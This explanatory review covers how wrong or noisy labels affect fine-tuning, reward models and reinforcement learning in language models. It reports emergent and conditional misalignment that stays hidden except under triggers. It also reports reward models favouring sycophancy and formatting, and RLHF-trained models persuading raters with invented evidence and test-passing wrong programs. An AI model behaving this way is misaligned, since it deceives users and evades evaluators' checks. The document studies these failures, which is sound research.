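*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. This is a problem for anyone who relies on raters, because they are most likely to miss subtle errors.

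Wang and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in training sets of 6,000 examples to find out how much bad data causes misalignment. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, or about 1,500 examples, while for code it appeared when 75% of the examples were insecure. They had also identified a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity inside the model that is strongest when it reads the words of morally questionable characters. This feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, or 300 examples, even though the model still passed every test of its behavior.

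They suggest that the model learned about such characters in pretraining. Making one of them more prominent is an easy way to fit thousands of harmful answers, but it also affects everything else the model writes. If so, emergent misalignment and weak-to-strong generalization have a similar cause. In both, the model goes beyond its labels to something it already knew, which may be the correct answer or the way a villain talks.

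Researchers disagree about the details. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and could use them to cause or reverse misalignment. Li and colleagues, who linked misalignment to closeness to the training data, argue that misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. They found no general direction in models' internal activity that carried over from one misaligned model to another.

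*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that the worst ones differ between models. A developer therefore can't set one safe limit on the number of bad examples for every dataset and model.

### Good data can hide the damage

Wang and colleagues also found that the effect was easy to reverse. The model that had learned to write insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers after training on about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, which suggests that a few good labels can restore good behavior as efficiently as bad ones can damage it.

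Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that such repairs may be less complete than they look. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as text in the programming language Python. This time, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned when 20% of the training data was insecure code, and 25.0% when 90% was. Some answers were misaligned even with 5% insecure code.

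Mixing in good data had taught the model when to misbehave. The good examples were conversations and the bad ones were code, so the model could fit the whole set by behaving badly only when the task looked like programming. Another mixture contained only recipes, and the ones for fish included poisonous ingredients. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model behaved well on ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the complaint was about a road trip.

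Adding good data afterward didn't fix the problem either. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the code. Some developers instead tell the model during training that the bad behavior is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to misbehave in general. This also worked on standard questions, but prompts similar in form to that instruction could bring the misalignment back, even if they meant the opposite. The security-class version of the original experiment had the same flaw in GPT-4.1.

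Smaller open models follow this pattern too. In one experiment from *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical data misbehaved in 22.8% of its answers when the prompt contained a trigger from training. Adding as much good data as the experiment allowed only reduced this rate to 18.5%. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.5%.

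A developer who tests such a model on ordinary questions will conclude that the bad labels did no harm. To find the harm, someone has to guess which situations resemble the bad examples, which is hard without knowing there were any.

It is less clear that honest mistakes would cause this damage. In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately generated the bad answers, usually by asking a model for something wrong or harmful. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, although question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents did. Outdated dosages would probably point to an out-of-date source rather than a malicious one. But people who are regularly fooled by answers designed to please them might unknowingly approve a set of examples that looks much more like deception.

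### Whether human mistakes are harder to filter out

The main objection to the encouraging results, which Burns and colleagues raise themselves, is that small models make different mistakes from people. They found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, even though a larger model has more capacity to learn them. They suggest that one pretrained model's errors may be hard for another to fit. Human errors may be easier, because a language model is trained on text full of people's misconceptions, biases and outdated advice. It may therefore predict a rater's mistakes as easily as the student in the example recognized the old guidelines. It would then be close to the human simulator that Christiano, Cotra and Xu warn about, which answers as a person would rather than using the information it has.

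To test an extreme version of this, Burns and colleagues added a sentence giving the teacher's answer to each question, so the student could copy it without having to predict anything. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the method that strengthens the student's confidence, it fell from around 80% to under 5%.

Real human labels must fall somewhere between this test and the main experiments. A model can filter out unpredictable mistakes, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, as it would a small model's scattered errors. But it can predict the mistakes raters make by following an old handbook, so it may learn to repeat them. How much a student improves on human labels therefore depends on how many of the mistakes are predictable, which experiments with small teachers can't measure.

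The reward-modeling results don't measure it either, although they involve human preferences. The "correct" labels in that task were human raters' choices, so a student that reproduced every choice, including any that reflected an unjustified preference for longer replies, would have recovered the whole gap.

A second difference is that the student, GPT-4, had probably already read questions much like those in the language tasks, along with their answers, so even poor labels could bring the answers out. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues tested this with image models that had learned from pictures without labels or captions. The teacher was an older program that classified 56.6% of images correctly. The better student reached 64.2% with the teacher's labels and 74.9% with correct labels, so it recovered about 42% of the gap when trained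 on the teacher's labels. Weak labels can therefore bring out knowledge that nobody taught the model in words, though people could still recognize everything in the pictures.

The researchers also had correct labels throughout. They used these labels to train the teachers and to check students many times while developing their methods, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. People supervising a system that knows more than they do would have to choose a method without such checks, or rely on results from easier tasks.

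A more direct test would use human labelers who know less than the model, and Burns and colleagues suggest recruiting third graders. A child might label a whale as a fish, a mistake that appears many times in the model's training text, and the model could learn that mistake as a rule.

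## Learning preferences from a few comparisons

The comparisons that train a reward model contain little information. Each one records which answer the rater preferred but not why.

### Fitting scores to choices

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.2 − 0.4))) = 0.69

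Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, −log P(the answer the rater chose). If the rater chooses A, the loss is 0.37 and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.17 and training narrows the gap, with an adjustment more than twice as large. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model had given the rejected answer, so a surprising choice has more influence than an expected one, whether or not the rater made a mistake.

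Over many similar pairs, these adjustments balance when the predicted probability matches how often raters actually choose A. If A is clearly better but raters pick B by accident 10% of the time, the gap settles at ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If they do so 30% of the time, it settles at about 0.85. Random error therefore shrinks the gap but leaves A ahead. If most raters make the same mistake about such pairs, B ends up ahead.

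Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped labels at random in the training data of two reward models. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy in predicting choices by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between its scores for the two answers halved when 16% of the labels were swapped, and the larger model's gap halved at 33%. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a developer who checks only accuracy will miss most of this damage.

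### Learning from other people's preferences

A model can need fewer comparisons from each person if it learns in advance how preferences vary between people. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on more than a million generated choices by imaginary users. The model learned to predict each user's next choice from a few earlier ones. It could then infer a new person's tastes from a few choices in its prompt, without further training. Its personalized answers beat an ordinary model's 87% of the time for imaginary users and 70% for real ones.

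In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) assume that each person's preferences are a weighted mix of a few basic reward functions. For a new user, only the weights are unknown, and ten responses from the user are enough to estimate them. People preferred the resulting answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time.

Both methods leave little room for mistakes. Singh and colleagues observe that N choices can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, so ten choices can distinguish at most 1,024. If each choice has a 10% chance of being a mistake, all ten are right only 35% of the time. The model may still detect a mistake if no plausible user would have made that combination of choices. But if some users prefer long answers, the model can't distinguish them from a person who picks long answers out of haste.

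### Asking only informative questions

Another way to save labels is to choose which pairs people compare. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* selects pairs with close estimated scores, because their outcomes are hardest to predict. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also estimates which answers would be most informative, but two of its methods favor pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. It matched or beat ordinary data collection with as little as a sixth of the annotated data.

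The choice between near-ties and clear cases matters because labeling mistakes do more harm in near-ties. Wu swapped the labels on either the closest or the clearest 30% of pairs. Swapping the closest pairs reversed 40% of the smaller reward model's preferences, compared with 23% for the clearest pairs and 44% when half of all labels were swapped at random. A single wrong choice between two nearly equal answers does little harm, but consistent mistakes of this kind train the model to reward the wrong qualities.

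A mistake also affects which pair the method selects next, which is why *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025) calls noisy comparisons "double trouble." If an early mistake wrongly suggests that a user dislikes technical detail, the method may use its remaining questions on the wrong issue.

Some methods try to detect mistaken choices afterward. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method reduces the weight of comparisons whose labels conflict with the model's predictions and leaves the rest at full weight. They prove that finding every reversed label, with only one label per pair, requires differences in quality that grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs, a condition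 that near-ties don't meet. The guarantee also assumes that the model's first fit already points in the right direction. If the model has learned a mistake its raters share, the method would keep the mistaken labels at full weight and might reduce the weight of the correct ones.

### Turning comparisons into a rubric

A language model can also turn comparisons into a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge model then applies. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, needed only 70 comparisons for this, in three steps:

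1. For each comparison, a model writes criteria that explain the rater's choice. If a judge using those criteria picks the other answer, the model revises them, up to ten times.
2. An algorithm selects about 60 criteria that differ as much as possible in meaning.
3. A model organizes them under five headings.

With this rubric, the small model Qwen3-8B chose the better answer 80.9% of the time on RewardBench2, a standard test for reward models. A reward model built on the same base model and trained on 26 million comparisons scored 78.2%. Qwen3-8B already scored 74.4% without any rubric, so the 70 comparisons added 6.5 points, and the result doesn't show that they contain as much information as the 26 million. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 86.7% without a rubric and gained only 0.2 points from one. A different reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 86.5%, so Qwen3-8B with the rubric didn't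 beat the best trained reward models of its size.

The first step treats every label as correct. If a rater prefers an answer with an outdated dose, the model must revise its criteria until they favor that answer, perhaps by rewarding "established clinical practice". The second step may not remove such a criterion, because it selects for variety and an odd criterion adds variety.

The advantage of a rubric is that people can read it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a rubric-based reward model to preferences that a language model had expressed while following Claude's constitution. The constitution discourages sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts), but the reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because sycophancy was a separate item in the rubric, the researchers could find the problem and penalize sycophancy. This substantially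 reduced how much the trained models' ratings of a text depended on whether the user claimed to like it. Somebody still has to recognize which criteria are bad, and that would be harder if a bad criterion sounded reasonable.

### When "longer" and "correct" fit equally well

In the medical example, suppose a doctor compares five pairs of answers and chooses the correct one each time. In all five pairs, the correct answer is also the longer one. The labels support "correct" and "longer" equally, so the learner keeps whichever rule its prior favored. If that was "longer", the learner still prefers longer answers, even though the doctor judged every pair correctly.

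If the longer answer is correct in 90% of pairs, there is a 59% chance that five random pairs will all fit both rules. Separating the rules requires showing the doctor a pair in which the shorter answer is correct. A method that selects informative questions might find such a pair, but the label will help only if the doctor can tell which answer is correct.

Wu's experiment suggests that a reward model's prior may favor longer outputs. After Wu swapped half the labels, they contained no information about quality, but the model's scores still rose with length. The correlation between score and length was .39, compared with .16 when the labels were correct.

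### How little shallow judgment it takes

A pretrained model doesn't always favor the wrong rule so strongly, but a few comparisons may be enough to teach it that rule. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every comparison containing bold text or lists from a set of training data. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had that formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred a formatted answer to an otherwise identical plain one. An unbiased model would do so 50% of the time.

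| Formatted pairs added, as a share of the data | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The original dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 comparisons. So few were enough partly because the researchers had removed all other evidence about formatting, which left no labels to contradict them. The two answers in each added pair also differed only in formatting. In ordinary data, some raters would prefer a good plain answer to a bad formatted one. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a model learns a shallow preference when nothing in the data opposes it. A preference for length would be similarly unopposed in a small dataset where the longer answer is always the correct one.

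Ordinary datasets contain weaker versions of the same pattern. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The models were then tested on pairs of answers created to differ mainly in length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They favored structured answers 89.5% of the time and disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of all cases.

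The disagreement was smallest for structure, at about 15%, because people liked structured answers too. It was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. The reward model may have amplified a slight preference in the training data into a strong one, but the correlation between them doesn't prove this. Training on extra pairs that penalized each bias reduced the overall disagreement only to 32.5%.

Developers have known for years that reward models prefer long answers, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on mathematics problems with correct answers of different lengths. An older model favored long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, were more likely to choose a wrong answer when the correct one was long. All five also preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones, and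 their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and uncertainty by removing a single pattern from the model's internal activity. This did not work for sycophancy, which is hard to separate from legitimate agreement. Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't solve the sycophancy problem, since the judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

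### How optimization enlarges a small error

A reward model can match people's judgments on almost every ordinary answer and still be a poor guide for training. Suppose 1% of a model's medical answers cite an impressive but invented study, and the reward model scores those answers above all others. If it scores the rest correctly, a test on random answers will rarely reveal the problem.

Now suppose the developer uses best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The chance of getting an invented study is 1% with one answer, 47% with 64, and over 99% with 500, because a single answer with an invented study is enough for it to be picked. Selection makes a rare error the usual result, even though the reward model hasn't changed. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, since it makes high-scoring answers more common and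 then searches among those for even higher scores.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labeled the comparisons, a smaller proxy model learned from them, and the researchers selected or trained outputs to score well on the proxy. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed the formula

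gold score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the original model's, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β reflects how fast the proxy's errors take over. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a penalty for drifting from the original model didn't produce a measurably better gold score at a given distance. It limited how far the model went, much as stopping early would.

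The labels in this experiment were correct by definition, since the gold model supplied both the labels and the final grade. Over-optimization can therefore occur even when raters make no mistakes, if the reward model learns imperfectly from their labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger proxy models and more data can reduce the problem in this setup. With human labels, more data would not remove the raters' systematic errors.

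Small biases grow in the same way. When Zhang and colleagues used their biased reward models to train language models, the language models used more bold text and lists. The increase was larger in methods that kept scoring the language model's newest answers, because those methods could keep exploiting the bias. Formatting is easier to change than content, so changing it is often the simplest way to raise a score.

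Correcting one bias can make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a penalty for length while training a small Llama model. Its answers became shorter but also more overconfident, and it answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. When the model was trained without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed the same. Long answers and confident ones had both earned high scores, so when length was penalized, training favored confidence more.

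Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of ordinary outputs can show whether a correction has removed a bias, replaced it with another or gone too far. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every output in the set, because the failures occur in outputs that only the newly trained model produces. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to rule out these failures. They recommend measuring several biases at once and testing outputs produced by optimizing against the corrected reward model. Someone has to judge those outputs, which are the ones that training has made most appealing.

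### When training makes raters worse at judging

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether people can still judge such outputs. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers had the correct answers to the questions and a full set of tests for the programs.

The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one based on general chatbot preferences and one on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they first watched students check code. The students usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the full set. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.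 Neither group knew whether the work came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

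Approval rose in all three experiments, but correctness barely changed. The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. They also wrote wrong programs that were harder to read but passed all the tests the students thought of. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote more tests, but still made more mistakes.

The question-answering results have a serious weakness. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of questions were unanswerable, and the reward model never saw the stories. Neither the reward model nor the model being trained had the information to tell right answers from wrong ones, so training could only reward arguments for sounding persuasive.

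The critics repeated the experiment that used general preferences, with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and correctness no longer fell as the reward increased. With the shortened stories, the newer model learned little, but it didn't exploit the reward either. The critics didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

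The original numbers are therefore poor evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. But the two sets of experiments together show why recognition matters, because the same kind of feedback made answers more persuasive but not more accurate when the reward model couldn't compare them with the story, and improved accuracy when it could. A doctor who has no time to look up a cited study is in a similar position to the reward model without the story.

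*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related pattern in other tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's replies received a perfect satisfaction rating, far more than before, but the model also made more unverified claims and more statements that were true but misleading.

### Where the rater's choice is the standard

One reply is that some choices can't be mistaken in the usual sense. If a user prefers short film reviews, no outside fact makes that preference wrong. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) explains that whether this reply works depends on the rater's role. Raters who apply the designers' policy extend the designers' judgment, so the designers can overrule them. Raters who judge whether a dose is correct provide evidence about a fact, and they can be wrong. Raters may also have authority, in which case their choice helps decide what the system should do. Coyne argues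 that authority requires more than being hired to label data. The raters should be a random or representative sample of the public, and the designers must agree to be bound by their choices.

When a user chooses the style of her own assistant, the answers are for her, so the rule behind her choices is nearly the same as the rule the assistant is meant to learn. This is why a few comparisons can work so well in personalization. A majority of raters can't determine what she likes, and disagreement among them isn't a sign of error.

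A comparison can involve both taste and fact. A patient may prefer one medical answer because its tone is gentler, even though its dose is wrong. Coyne recommends separating such dimensions and collecting judgments on each from suitable people. The patient could choose the tone while a pharmacist checks the dose. If the patient makes a single overall choice instead, a reward model trained on such choices may learn that a gentle tone makes up for a dangerous dose.

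Even in matters of taste, a recorded choice may not reflect a settled preference. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and then sometimes showed them the rejected answer as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of the swaps, and many defended the answer they had rejected. This suggests that many of their original preferences were too weak to rely on much, though it doesn't mean that 91% of their choices were wrong.

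A user's choice also shows only which answer she prefers in that comparison. Someone who picks the answer with a list in two of three comparisons has not asked for a list in every reply, but a model trained heavily on her choices may still produce one every time. She can easily correct this because she can recognize the replies she likes.

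## Reinforcement learning from few or wrong rewards

Some tasks leave no room for taste and don't need a person to judge each output. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a developer can replace the reward model with a program that compares the model's final answer with an answer key. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
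2. The checker gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group: advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight answers match the key, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The matching answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all or none of the eight match, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

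The human label is the answer key. One key can grade any number of attempts, so it provides much more feedback than a single comparison between two outputs, but a mistake in it can also affect every attempt it grades.

### Learning from one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model with extra pretraining on mathematics, on a single problem. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same accuracy.

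The researchers found the problem by training on all 1,209 and ranking them by how much the model's success rate on each varied during training. But almost every problem they tried on its own raised the score by about 30 points or more, except those on which the model rarely earned a reward.

Each training step used 1,024 attempts at the same problem. The model's success rate on that problem leveled off within 100 steps, while its accuracy on other problems kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Eventually its reasoning about the training problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with correct calculations, but its reasoning on the test problems stayed readable and accurate.

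Another problem that worked well asks for the speed of the wind pushing on a sail. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the answer key gives 12.8, so training rewarded the less accurate answer. Before training, the model usually got every step right up to the cube root. It answered 12.7 in 57.8% of attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3%.

The model can't have learned algebra from one slightly wrong number. Some of the improvement came from learning the expected answer format, as it also did with the full training set. Wang and colleagues raised the MATH-500 score by 27.4 points with no reward, using only a term in the training objective that encourages varied output. This is strong evidence that training elicited ability the model already had, since most of the gain was available without any label.

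*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved a model's results in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects worked even better.

### Random rewards

Even when a model trains with only one label, its reward depends on its answer. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues removed that dependence by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards.

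The gain didn't carry over to Llama and OLMo 2 models, which improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest held after the model's release.

One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on random or incorrect rewards makes Qwen retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning.

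Other explanations focus on the training algorithm, which limits how far each update can move the model. Shao and colleagues suspect this limit favors what the model already tends to do, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. The paper's training problems came from datasets that aren't in the published list of Qwen2.5-Math's sources.

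Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards can also help on newly generated problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its development. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but hardly at all with random ones. Versions saved after the developers had begun a final stage of pretraining on selected, task-focused text sometimes improved a lot with random rewards.

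Mao and colleagues took a version from just before this final stage and one from early in it, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Since the training data were identical, the difference came from what each version had already learned.

The largest gains come from single runs. With another set of answers, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in the best of 16 runs, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. A developer needs correct answers to identify the best run, so one with only random rewards wouldn't know which model to keep.

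### Checking the wrong answers

Shao and colleagues also trained a model using incorrect answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the answer key. It came within about 5 points of a model trained on correct answers, which suggested that label quality hardly mattered.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) looked at 20 of these supposedly wrong keys and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognize a correct answer written in a different form. Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to every problem, compared the "wrong" keys with these lists, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with keys that really were wrong.

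After training on these problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was less accurate than after training on correct keys, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another contest. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any final answer in a box, right or wrong. The wrong keys may still have improved the model's formatting, but there was no sign that they improved its mathematics.

Because the wrong keys were answers the model already tended to give, the model could earn rewards without finding better reasoning. Its solutions to AIME problems averaged 1,343 tokens with correct keys and 932 with wrong ones. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than it had before training.

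Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers as answer keys, which left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before training. Almost every answer is wrong under a random key, whereas a random reward doesn't depend on the answer, so this result doesn't refute the gains from random rewards. The strongest evidence for caution about those gains is still that they mostly disappeared on newer tests and other models.

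Real human mistakes also made models less accurate. BIRD is a dataset for training models to turn questions in English into database queries. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of its examples and found errors in 372, or 62%. One researcher proposed each correction and a second checked it. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

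Changing the algorithm didn't make up for bad labels. Zhu and Kang tested five modified training methods on mathematics problems with half of the answer keys wrong. One method was designed for faulty rewards, and they gave it the true error rate. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than ordinary training on correct keys.

### Why some models can learn from less

These experiments don't explain why some models do so much better than others with poor supervision. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Qwen's pretraining covered mathematics and science well, but neither family's pretraining included much like the graph puzzles.

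Trained on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 by the time its training reward leveled off, after about 300 steps. Llama 3.2 3B gained 10.8 points, and its reward leveled off after 55 steps. Llama seemed to learn the eight problems quickly without learning much that applied to others. Many of its correct answers also came after reasoning that didn't support them.

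The researchers then trained the models on up to 2,048 problems and replaced some of the answer keys with each model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the keys wrong, most models did about as well as they had with correct keys. Qwen kept its gains in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong. Llama got worse once half the keys were wrong, and so did Qwen on the graph puzzles. On mathematics, Llama earned nearly the same training reward whatever share of the keys was wrong, so it learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

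The models that learned most from eight problems were therefore also the least affected by wrong answer keys. Both abilities seem to come from the prior. A model that already reasons well about a subject needs little evidence to apply that skill, and scattered wrong answers don't give it a better alternative. High prior odds for the intended rule had the same two effects in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule.

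To test this explanation, Rahman and colleagues changed the prior of the base version of Llama 3.2 3B. They pretrained it further on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then fine-tuned it on about 43,500 worked solutions. The model could then learn from eight problems and from answer keys that were 70% wrong. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect. The researchers had kept only worked solutions with correct final answers, so the model's ability to learn from wrong keys depended on tens of thousands of correct answers.

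### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

A checker can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. The true-positive rate is the share of right answers it rewards, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that when errors are random, the direction of learning depends on the difference between them:

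J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

A perfect checker has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. J is negative if the checker rewards wrong answers more often than right ones. Only the difference between these two rates matters because the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels any reward that right and wrong answers share.

In their simplest model, p is the probability that the language model answers a problem wrongly, and it changes at the rate

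dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Every other factor is positive while the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of J decides which way p moves. Above zero, the model makes fewer and fewer mistakes. Below zero, it makes more and more. If the model never gets a problem right, p is 1 and the rate is zero, so even a perfect checker can't teach it anything. This is why some of the hardest problems failed as single training examples.

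Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while flipping some of the rewards at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

| Right programs rewarded | Wrong programs rewarded | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
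| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model still learned from a checker that rejected 70% of its correct programs. With a checker only slightly worse than a coin toss, the model lost almost all its ability to do the task. At the same J, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones.

The theory also predicts that any J above zero leads to the same final accuracy, and that errors only delay it. At a J of 0.5, training would take roughly twice as long. The experiments ended after 1,410 steps, too early to confirm this. The prediction assumes no penalty for drifting from the original model. With a penalty like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, the model settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so random errors can permanently lower accuracy.

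### Two judges with the same accuracy

Rad and colleagues' formula assumes that a checker is equally likely to make a mistake on any question. The following hypothetical example, which is not from their paper, applies the formula to each question separately. Two judges grade a model's medical answers, and both are right 80% of the time. The first judge's mistakes are random. The second is always wrong on questions about dosages, which make up a fifth of the total, and always right on the rest.

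| | Random slips | Always wrong on dosages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the judge | 80% | 80% |
| J over all questions | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| J on dosages | 0.6 | −1 |
| J on other questions | 0.6 | 1 |
| Model's predicted final accuracy | 100% | 80% |

(The overall J of the second judge assumes that the model starts out equally good at both kinds of question.)

Suppose the model answers a dosage question ten times and is right five times. A perfect judge would give the right answers an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The first judge rewards, on average, four of the five right answers and one of the five wrong ones, so their average advantages are +0.6 and −0.6. The model still learns to give the right answers, but more slowly than with a perfect judge. The second judge gives the right answers −1 and the wrong ones +1, so the model learns the wrong doses as fast as it would learn the right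 ones from a perfect judge.

Neither the judges' accuracy nor their overall J distinguishes them, so a developer would have to test dosages separately.

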